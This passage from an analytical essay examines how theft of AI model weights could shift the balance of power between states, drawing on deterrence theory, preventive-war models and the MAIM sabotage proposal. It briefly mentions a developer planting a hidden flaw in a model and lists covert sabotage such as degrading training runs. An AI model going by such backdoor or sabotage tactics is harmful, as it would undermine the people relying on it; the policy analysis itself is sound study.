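Chinese hackers accessed about 18 times as much data as a 2.8-terabyte model contains. But those files described aircraft that Chinese factories still had to build. A file of weights is much closer to a finished product, because a thief with suitable chips and the right code can use it to do the same work as its owner. The equivalent in aviation would be stealing a working F-22 and being able to copy it at almost no cost.

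This difference removes most of the obstacle that Gilli and Gilli describe, at least for a state that only wants to run the model. They quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Training stores the results of much trial and error in the weights, so a thief can benefit from them even if no engineer can explain how they work. Tacit knowledge still matters to a state that wants to build the next model, which may need to recruit someone like Slater. It also matters in weapons, because a model that flies a drone has to work with the drone's sensors, radio links and controls. Gilli and Gilli expect such systems to become harder to imitate as they grow more complex.

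Rubber seeds resemble model weights more closely than blueprints do, because growers could use them without understanding how a rubber tree makes latex. They needed only land with the right climate. In 1876 Henry Wickham, an English planter, shipped about 70,000 seeds from Brazil to London. By the eve of the First World War, plantations in Asia produced more rubber than Brazil. This took decades, mainly because trees grow slowly, whereas anyone can copy a file in hours.

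A stolen model needs suitable chips, just as rubber trees need the right climate, and here the older cases remain a good guide. A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb more than any missing secret did. Later, an American spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union got round this by illegally buying better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba. A government that steals model weights and smuggles in chips would be doing much the same thing.

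Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead to navies that were more willing to reorganise around it. The same could happen with AI, which should worry the leading powers. A state that stole a model and rebuilt its intelligence service around it could get more from the model than the owner's government, which might use it only to speed up existing work. That advantage could last even after both had newer models.

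Suspicions like Beria's about his spies would be less of a problem with stolen model weights, because a thief can test the model in an afternoon and see whether it performs as well as the original. But good test results would not rule out a flaw that the developer planted, so an intelligence service might use the copy for research and hesitate to give it control of anything important.

The main difference is how long the victim has to respond. After the leak or theft, Slater needed about a year to get his machines running, Germany took several years to match the *Dreadnought*, and the Soviet Union took longer still to test a bomb. During those years the original owner could build more or develop something better. A state that already has the chips and engineers might put stolen weights to work within weeks. It could also do so unnoticed. American officials detected the first Soviet nuclear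 test and announced it less than a month later, but a government could run a stolen model in a data centre without any comparable event to reveal it.

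## Could one theft overturn a balance of power overnight?

A state that steals a model's weights can match the owner's model, but the theft alone can't give it a better one. Theft removes the owner's lead in model quality, whereas conquest moves strength from the loser to the winner. Losing that lead can still upset a balance of power if the thief has more compute than the owner, because the thief can then run more copies of the same model.

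In a hypothetical world of three powers, each power's strength comes entirely from AI and equals the quality of its best model multiplied by its compute. A has a model of quality 10 and 6 units of compute. B has a model of quality 5 and 10 units of compute. C also has a model of quality 5, but only 3 units of compute.

| What happens | A | B | C | Strongest power against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
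| No theft | 60 | 50 | 15 | A has 60 against 65 |
| B copies A's model | 60 | 100 | 15 | B has 100 against 75 |
| C copies A's model | 60 | 50 | 30 | A has 60 against 80 |
| Both copy A's model | 60 | 100 | 30 | B has 100 against 90 |

A's strength stays at 60 throughout. Copying the model doubles the strength of either thief. C has too little compute for this to matter much, but B becomes stronger than A and C together. If both copy the model, B prevails because it has 10 of the 19 units of compute. Once every power runs the same model, a balance can last only if none of them has more than half the compute.

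B could also upset the balance by capturing 2 of A's units of compute. A would fall to 40 and B would rise to 60, more than the combined 55 of A and C. A would find this harder to recover from than a theft, which leaves it with all its chips and the ability to develop a better model. After a theft, A would need a model of quality about 14 to restore the balance if C kept its old one. If A shared the new model with C, a quality of about 11 would be enough, because the two would run it on 9 units of compute. The restored balance would last only until B stole the new model too.

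B doesn't need to steal anything if it can develop a model of quality just over 7.5 by distilling A's model or through its own research. The balance lasts only while A stays well ahead, so a theft may only end it sooner.

In the real world, the United States has the most compute, at 72 to 75 percent in the estimates given earlier, and most of the best models. By this formula, it would outweigh all other countries combined by nearly three to one even if everyone ran the same model. A Chinese theft would therefore narrow the American lead without reversing it. A theft would be more dangerous if the victim had the better model and the thief had more compute, as would happen if China developed the best model and an American agency stole it.

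### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Multiplying quantity by quality has a precedent. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, the political scientist Michael Beckley measures national power by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per head, using GDP per head as a rough indicator of military efficiency.

Multiplying compute by model quality means assuming that ten units of compute running a poor model can do as much as five units running a model twice as good. That may be roughly right for translating documents, but it fails for tasks that weak models cannot do at all. For example, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in its tests, and a thousand copies might have done no better.

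Suppose strength depends on breaking into well-defended networks, and only models of quality 8 or more can do this. Then A starts with a strength of 60 and the others have none, so there is no balance to upset. If C steals A's model, A still dominates by 60 to 30. If B steals it, B replaces A as the dominant power by 100 to 60.

Theft would be much less dangerous if some level of strength protected a state from any rival, however strong. If that level were 30, C would be safe once it had copied A's model, even if B had copied it too.

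Rented compute would let a small power do more with a stolen model. C would need just over 11 units to outweigh A and B together, so it would have to rent about 8 from countries outside the example. If it rented from B instead, it would have to rent only about 5.4, because each unit would also weaken B. But C would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines, which the owner could switch off.

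The powers in the example also have no strength apart from AI. If each drew another 25 units from its population, industry and conventional forces, B would have 125 after its theft, the same as A and C together. If each drew more than 25, the balance would hold. Pruet and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, so these other sources probably still add far more than 25 units on this scale.

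Finally, the sums assume that A and C would act together. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) examined three ancient systems of three great powers, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Motin explains why with an example in which the powers have strengths of 9, 6 and 3. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the middle power, it ends with 5 and its partner with 13. If it helps the middle power defeat the strongest, it ends with 6 and its partner with 12, which is still worrying but slightly better. By this logic C should side with A after B's theft, but their combined strength would be only 75.

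Scholars disagree about how safe three-power systems are. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) argued that a system of three is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable. In Motin's summary of the reasoning, if one of three roughly equal powers attacks another, the third has to help the victim or face a much stronger winner. Motin himself thinks such systems are especially warlike, because any two powers can crush the third. He also expects that when one power suddenly declines, the others will race to seize its resources. A theft of model weights gives them less reason to do so, since the victim keeps its strength.

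### From a copied file to an advantage

Only the copying could happen overnight, and a strict cap on outgoing data could slow even that. A state that already had the chips and engineers would probably need weeks to put the model to work. In the example, B would have to move more than half of its compute to the stolen model before it outweighed A and C. Before the move, ministries and companies might be relying on those chips to run B's own model.

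Military or political advantage usually takes longest to gain. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories, training and many small policy decisions. In another chapter, Karl Mueller assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks, would need more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and militaries.

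Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then obtain the results through espionage, expecting to put them to better use. If that is the plan, the contest would continue after the theft, and the United States would still have years to adopt its own technology faster.

Some uses of a stolen model avoid most of the delay. If an intelligence service already has access to an enemy's network, a model that finds flaws in that network could help within days. The victim may not notice this use, but it has a fair chance of seeing a new drone factory. If the factory takes two years to build, the victim may have replaced its model several times by then, but newer models would not make a good drone design any worse.

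### Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons

Fearon argues that a state can fall far behind in AI and still protect itself if it has secure nuclear forces. He uses "AGI" broadly, for anything from current frontier models to systems far more capable than people. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do this.

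North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. In the invented example, even with a strength of 1,000, B could not safely invade A if A could destroy some of B's cities. B cannot copy A's missiles and submarines, which are physical, and they protect A even after its AI has leaked.

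B could escape this threat only by destroying A's nuclear weapons before A used them, or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both very unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys, or move submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

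The chances would not be independent if the attacker could disable many weapons at once by cutting the defender's communications. Fearon replies that states already isolate much of this equipment from outside networks and could do so more rigorously. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered.

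Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse problems. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys greatly increase the number of objects to track. A state could also do without missiles by smuggling a small bomb into the enemy's country or sending one into a port on an underwater drone. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks it did so partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

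### States without nuclear weapons, and pressure short of invasion

Most countries, including Japan and Germany, have no nuclear weapons of their own. They can rely on a nuclear ally, but *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* points out that a state finds it harder to show that it would retaliate for an ally than for itself. A theft that made a hostile neighbour much stronger would therefore worry Japan more than it would worry France, which has its own arsenal.

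Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AGI will favour the defender in conventional war once more than one state has it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. If he is right, a small non-nuclear state could become a good deal safer by copying its neighbour's model, even without matching the neighbour's compute.

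Nuclear weapons are also less useful against pressure short of invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued that secure nuclear forces would limit the dominance a state could gain from AI. They cited Russia, which can resist American pressure on issues it cares about by raising the risk of nuclear escalation.

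No sensible government would run that risk over every stolen database or disrupted company. Mueller notes that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and that nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies. A state with a stolen model and plenty of chips could mount hundreds of such attacks, and the victim might lose a great deal even though no single attack justified a nuclear threat.

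A nuclear arsenal also does not stop a rival's economy from growing faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country that led in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. In its simplest model, a larger economy grows faster because it can invest more output in creating AI and robot workers. If two economies start at 60 and 40, the smaller one reaches only 60 by the time the larger one doubles to 120. A country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away like this, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

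Forethought calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. It is fairly convinced by the objection that lagging countries can copy or steal what the leader has to discover, in which case theft would help preserve a balance of power.

### Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable?

Fearon's argument depends on the forces remaining secure. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world", and that if AGI undermines it, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

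Even before the recent advances in AI, some scholars thought that nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to locate, and that the mere impression that a rival could locate them might undermine deterrence.

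An attacker would not need certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* gives a formula for the smallest prize, V*, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I can be read as the cost of the strike itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 1, the prize would have to be worth about 1,002 to justify a strike with a 50 percent chance of success, 112 at 90 percent, and 11 at 99 percent. Deterrence could therefore weaken a great deal before a disarming strike became certain to work. However, the formula assumes that leaders know π, and Fearon's point about rehearsal is that they would not. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* also argues that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, which is plausible when D is this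 large.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless concludes that deterrence would fail in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no credible second strike. This conclusion is almost the opposite of Fearon's view, and defending it requires explaining how the winner would deal with submarines already at sea.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been out of reach because of their cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. The leading state could then afford large numbers of radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, and lasers that find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors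 in orbit would stop any missiles that survived the first strike. The defender could build more missiles and submarines, but each would cost more than the attacker spent to counter it.

The cost argument is weaker than it looks because Pimpale's illustration assumes a larger price cut than he forecasts. In the illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to the missile's price, and the defender could still add cheap decoys.

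Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes from two rocket companies, where research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of the cost of production, which includes materials and physical work. He expects larger savings in defence, where security rules and paperwork add to costs. A tenfold reduction is therefore possible, but the company accounts do not show it.

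Pimpale's scenario also requires one state to keep its lead in AI for years while it builds all this equipment. If the lagging state stole the leader's model in the meantime and had the compute and factories to use it, its own costs would fall too, which would help it protect its nuclear forces.

A stolen model could threaten nuclear forces much sooner if it found flaws in the systems that carry orders to them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that an adversary's AI could pose new threats to command and control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)* says it is likely that constant innovation could preserve the ability to retaliate, though at the risk of an arms race. But it notes that strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to modify. A government might need years to replace a communications system after a rival's model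 had found a way into it.

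## Does the prospect of a sudden shift make war or sabotage more likely?

A state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now, even if nobody has provoked it. Scholars call this preventive war. Leaders act on what they expect, so a feared shift in power can cause a war even if the shift would never have happened. A government that has just discovered a theft of model weights may attack before it knows whether the theft will change the balance of power by more than a little.

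### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states would do better to divide whatever they are disputing roughly as a war would have divided it, without fighting. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that rational leaders miss such bargains for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may find a bargain that both sides prefer to war but be unable to promise credibly to keep it, which is known as a commitment problem.

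A rising state has a commitment problem because it cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength. It may offer its rival a generous share for years to come in return for peace today. But the declining state can foresee that its rival, once stronger, can demand more, and that no government above states can stop it. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out when this problem leads to war, and a two-period version shows the reasoning.

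Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 in each period, and neither discounts the future. The declining state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and p₂ of winning one later. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c_A and the rising state's by c_B, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2p₁ − c_A.
2. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1.
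3. In the second period the rising state could expect (1 − p₂) − c_B from a war, so it will not accept less than that in a settlement. This leaves at most p₂ + c_B for the declining state.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p₂ + c_B.

The declining state fights if fighting is worth more than the best possible result of waiting, which is the case if:

2p₁ − p₂ − (c_A + c_B) > 1

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Total cost of war | Left-hand side | Result |
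|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Peace |

If each side's cost of fighting is 0.1, the declining state expects 1.7 from the war in the first row and the rising state expects 0.1. Both would do better by dividing the total of 2 peacefully, with 1.8 for the declining state and 0.2 for the rising state. But even if the declining state took the whole prize in the first period, it would need another 0.8 in the second to reach 1.8. By then the rising state could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would not accept 0.2.

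In this version, a state goes to war only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than its present chance of losing plus the total cost of war. A state with an even chance today would not fight even if it expected to lose everything tomorrow, as in the third row. That result depends on the model having only two periods. Powell also considers an indefinite dispute between patient states, in which a state's present chance of winning no longer matters. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, any fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war, including the fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how long leaders expect the new balance to last, and a lead of four to eight months is a much weaker reason for war than one that might last forever.

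The speed of a shift in power also affects the risk of war. In Powell's general condition, war comes when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If the same shift takes decades, the rising state has time to compensate its rival. Population and industry usually grow slowly enough for this, but copying a model may shift power too quickly, which makes it a more plausible cause of preventive war than most changes in territorial power.

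### A leader nearing a breakthrough

Suppose one state is close to building a model that could automate its AI research. Its rivals are then the declining states, and they may fear they will never catch up. The leader can promise to share the benefits, but if the breakthrough is as powerful as its rivals fear, nobody will be able to make the leader keep that promise.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state that risks being attacked doesn't reduce its own future power, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. A state leading in AI could do this in an unusual way, by giving its rivals a copy of its model's weights. The rivals would not have to trust the leader, because it could never take the copy back. But they would still have fewer chips, and the leader might have a better model a few months later.

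Weights are also awkward to bargain over because they come as a single file. States sometimes bargain over things that are sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. Powell, building on later work by Fearon, shows that they can do this peacefully if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, but that a large shift from one concession can lead to war. A state can hand over chips a thousand at a time, but half a file of weights is useless. The nearest equivalent to handing over weights gradually would be to share older models first.

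War would probably be too destructive for nuclear powers to start one over an expected shift. In the two-period version, 2p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 2, so a total cost above 1 rules out war however large the shift. The destruction of a few cities would far exceed that threshold. A nuclear-armed rival that fears a breakthrough is therefore more likely to look for a less destructive option.

### A theft that the victim discovers in time

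If a state discovers that a rival has stolen its model but not yet used it, the victim is the declining state and may have only a few weeks to act. An offer by the thief to delete its copy would do little to reassure the victim, which could not verify the deletion.

The victim can't bomb a file that may be stored anywhere. It would have to attack the data centres where the thief planned to run the model, which probably also serve the thief's ministries and companies. The thief would be likely to treat this as an attack on the country, so the victim would risk severe retaliation, and it might gain little. If the thief has few chips and the victim's chances would fall only from 0.8 to 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.7, well short of the threshold for war. The danger is greatest when the thief has more compute than the victim. Even then, the victim could spend the same weeks bringing forward its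 own next model without risking retaliation.

A short warning also leaves little time to plan a war, but just as little to check the facts or negotiate. The United States had years to consider attacking the Soviet Union before it built a large nuclear force. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, because a state that can deter its rival may still find it cheaper to fight one war than to keep deterring it forever. A state that has to replace its best model several times a year to stay ahead would also face a permanent expense, though probably not one large enough to make nuclear war seem preferable.

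Eisenhower did not attack. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), but did not attack it. These are only two cases, but in both, leaders saw a large shift coming, considered preventing it by force and decided against it.

### A theft that nobody notices

A victim that does not know about a theft has no reason to start a preventive war. The danger comes later, from Fearon's other cause of war, private information, because the victim does not know how strong the thief has become. Suppose the victim still thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, while the thief knows the true figure is 0.5. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, the victim expects the thief to accept anything above 0.1 of the prize (0.2 − 0.1). The thief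 knows it could expect 0.4 from a war (0.5 − 0.1), so it rejects an offer of 0.15, and the two may go to war.

The thief could avoid this by revealing what it has, but then the victim would look for the leak, repair the flaws the model had found and speed up its own work. The thief therefore has a good reason to keep quiet, even at some risk of war.

The thief may also feel pressed for time. If free models will match its stolen copy in four months, it is at its strongest now and faces the same temptation to strike early as any other declining state. This bears on an objection to Fearon's and Powell's models. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that in those models a rising state would keep the peace while its power grew. It gives Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples of weak but rising states that went to war anyway. A state with a stolen model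 might have reason to strike early if it expects its advantage to be brief and its long-term position to get worse.

### Suspicion without proof

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines power shifts that rivals cannot observe. They observe that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the decision, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, so that its rivals find out too late to stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely they are to attack a state that was not arming at all. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

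Stealing model weights is an almost perfect example of a hidden decision to arm. Satellites will see a state build a large data centre, but the building looks no different when it starts running a stolen model. A lack of reported thefts does little to reduce suspicion, since most thefts by states probably never become public. An innocent state could not prove its innocence, because no inspector can establish that a file does not exist anywhere in a country.

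Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger in the race to AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, and that a faster but more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps on transparency, but it gives no reason to think a fast race would be transparent.

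### Deterrence by sabotage

A state may find sabotage worthwhile even when its losses from war would be far too high. In the two-period example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 was too small to cause a war. Suppose sabotage has a 30 percent chance of preventing that fall by stopping a rival's project. It then saves 0.09 on average (0.3 × 0.3), so it is worth trying if the expected losses from it, including any retaliation, are smaller than that.

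Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that a state seeking AI dominance may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate other states. They expect other states to try to disable the project in either case, and argue that a state that foresees this will not make the attempt. They think AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is fairly easy and hard to defend against. Burying a data centre, for instance, would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

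They set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on a developer's communications, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

States would have to maintain this deterrent deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also want inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. An AI system might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules,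 though they call this speculative.

In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is the case in which the threat of attack keeps the peace because everyone can see who is arming. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough for this to work. The victim of a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked and can then retaliate, but a state that wants to stop an AI breakthrough has to act beforehand, on intelligence about what a rival may be about to achieve. It might miss a real breakthrough, or sabotage a project that was never a threat.

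The covert methods are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But an owner who blames a failed training run on bad luck will start again. Sabotage can deter owners only if they notice it, and then they may retaliate.

Easy copying also makes sabotage harder, because deleting a finished model achieves little if its owner has backups elsewhere. Saboteurs would do better to attack a model during training, or the chips and buildings needed to run it. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that drones can reach such buildings. But to hold back a large country for long, a saboteur would have to hit many sites repeatedly.

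Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues weakens the case for MAIM, though it does not discuss MAIM by name. If secure nuclear forces protect a state from invasion whatever happens in AI, a rival's breakthrough does not threaten the state's survival, and it has less reason to take extreme measures to stop the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI might overturn nuclear deterrence, so the disagreement depends on whether submarines and mobile missiles can stay hidden, although the reasoning behind MAIM requires only that one side fear they can't.

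The proposal is most plausible in a modest form. States will probably spy on and sometimes sabotage each other's AI projects, and a government planning an open bid for dominance would have to allow for that. It is much less clear that the threat would produce a stable standoff, because nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance or how a state would recognise one in time.

### Mueller's three ways to avert attacks

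Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes three approaches a state can take to stop others from attacking its AI projects.

| Approach | What the state does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hides, hardens and duplicates its facilities, or strikes the attacker's weapons first | It pays in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever is left unprotected |
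| Threaten and respond | Threatens to retaliate | The threat must be believable, and the state must know who attacked it |
| Reassure and reward | Shares technology, opens projects to inspection or leaves itself vulnerable | Rivals may doubt its intentions, and agreements can lapse |

Protection deters attacks only if they require money or effort, or put the attacker at risk. A rival might as well try an almost free cyberattack, even with a tiny chance of success. A company can cheaply protect its model weights from being destroyed by storing spare copies in several countries, but duplicating data centres costs billions.

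Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller argues, as he had earlier with two colleagues at RAND, that such a state might be happy to lose its own AI project if the leader lost a better one. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, and its rival may doubt that the leader would carry out that threat over a few ruined training runs. If the leader announces a precise red line, the rival can safely do anything short of it.

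Mueller thinks reassurance is essential, because a desperate state may attack even when its prospects are poor, as Japan did in 1941. However, he doubts that the United States could deliberately make its AI industry vulnerable, as MAIM seems to require. The industry is large and mostly privately owned, and much of it is duplicated. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter bad behaviour. A few nuclear warheads can do that much damage, but whether sabotage can is less certain.

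He adds that rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Online access to a model fits this rule because the owner can cut it off, whereas it cannot take back a copy of the weights. A leader should therefore hand over the weights if it wants to make its own promise believable, but sell access and keep the weights at home if it wants influence over its rival.

The approaches also conflict with each other. A state that protects itself well cannot also reassure rivals by remaining vulnerable, and sharing technology may calm a rival while making it better able to attack. Mueller favours measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing attacks, because they make a state safer without threatening others. He expects deterrence to prevent major wars between great powers, as it generally has since 1945, and worries more about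 small or deniable attacks that escalate.

### Do leaky laboratories calm rivals?

If a rival can steal the leader's model, it has less reason to attack the leader. In the first example, a state went to war because its chances were due to fall from 0.9 to 0.3. If it expects to steal the new model, and its chances to fall only to 0.7, the left-hand side drops from 1.3 to 0.9 and it stays at peace. A laboratory with weak security is also easier to watch, so its rivals are less likely to panic over a breakthrough that has not happened.

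Hendrycks and colleagues come close to making this argument. They want laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists out, but consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, so removing them would send much of the companies' talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that security measures this strict would raise the risk of escalation. Mueller gives the argument some support by suggesting that China might let the United States reach AGI first and then use spies to get the results. Mueller notes that China would probably see an attack as counterproductive if it had this plan.

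The argument applies only to the part of the leader's advantage that a thief can copy. If the leader also has five or seven times as many chips, a rival with the same model is still far behind and has a motive to attack data centres. Theft may also come too late if the new model gives its owner a lasting advantage within weeks.

Leaks also shift some of the fear from the rival to the leader. A leader that expects spies to steal each new model becomes the declining state after every theft. It may retaliate, or rush to exploit each model before it leaks. These risks have to be weighed against the reassurance that theft gives the rival.

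Poor security also helps saboteurs as well as spies, because someone with enough access to copy a model's weights may have enough to corrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of weights on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the aim was theft or sabotage, and a government that assumed the worst might respond to ordinary spying as if it were sabotage.

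Finally, a rival can rely on theft only while the leader's laboratory is poorly secured. If the leader made the six-month switch to SL5 that Thiergart and colleagues propose, a rival that had relied on its spies would see that it was about to lose access, perhaps just as the laboratory began to automate its research. It would have only those six months to steal, sabotage or attack. Weak security could therefore postpone a crisis and make it worse when it came. A leader that intends to secure its laboratories would be safer doing so early and gradually, while a rival can still do without its models.

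## Does easy copying help or hurt mutual checking?

When an AI model spreads to more holders, more of them may be able to resist or punish abuse. But more people can also use it to do harm, and some of them will be hard to find or punish. The effect therefore depends largely on who gets the copies, and would be very different if only three rival governments had the model than if ten million private users had it too.

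### The case for letting capability spread

Easy copying makes it hard for any power to keep a monopoly. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model that shows when this matters. They wrote it for contests between superintelligent AI systems, but the reasoning applies to states too. The leader needs time to prepare a decisive attack, while the follower has to catch up and then prepare a defence. The leader can dominate if:

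attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the attack takes ten months to prepare and the defence takes four. If the follower lags by eight months, its defence is ready after twelve, which is too late. If it lags by four months, its defence is ready after eight, before the leader can attack. Copying helps by shortening the lag. It can't help if the defence takes longer to prepare than the attack, because the follower then loses even with no lag. The model assumes the leader attacks as soon as it can, which is a poor assumption if the follower has nuclear weapons.

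Weaker states have another reason to want copies, since nobody can cut them off from weights they have already downloaded. The weakest power in the three-power example had too few chips to gain much strength from a copy, but it could still use one to run its ministries and cyber defences during a dispute with both of the others.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a July 2024 public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that America's adversaries were good enough at espionage to steal closed models anyway. He therefore expected secrecy to leave the best models with a few big companies and hostile governments, while universities and small firms went without. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, institutions with more compute could hold back bad actors with less.

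Meta had commercial reasons to favour this view. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the company acknowledges benefiting when many people build on its models. But Zuckerberg's point about spies is serious, since no laboratory has shown that it can stop determined espionage by a leading state.

Cheap drones show that diffusion can help a weaker country, though the help can fade. Ukraine used them to scout and strike a larger, better-equipped army. Commey points out that the early advantage shrank once both sides had drones, and that cheap attacks then forced defenders to buy expensive countermeasures. Ukraine would presumably have been worse off if Russia alone had had drones. The comparison is imperfect because drones need factories and operators, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights.

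### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

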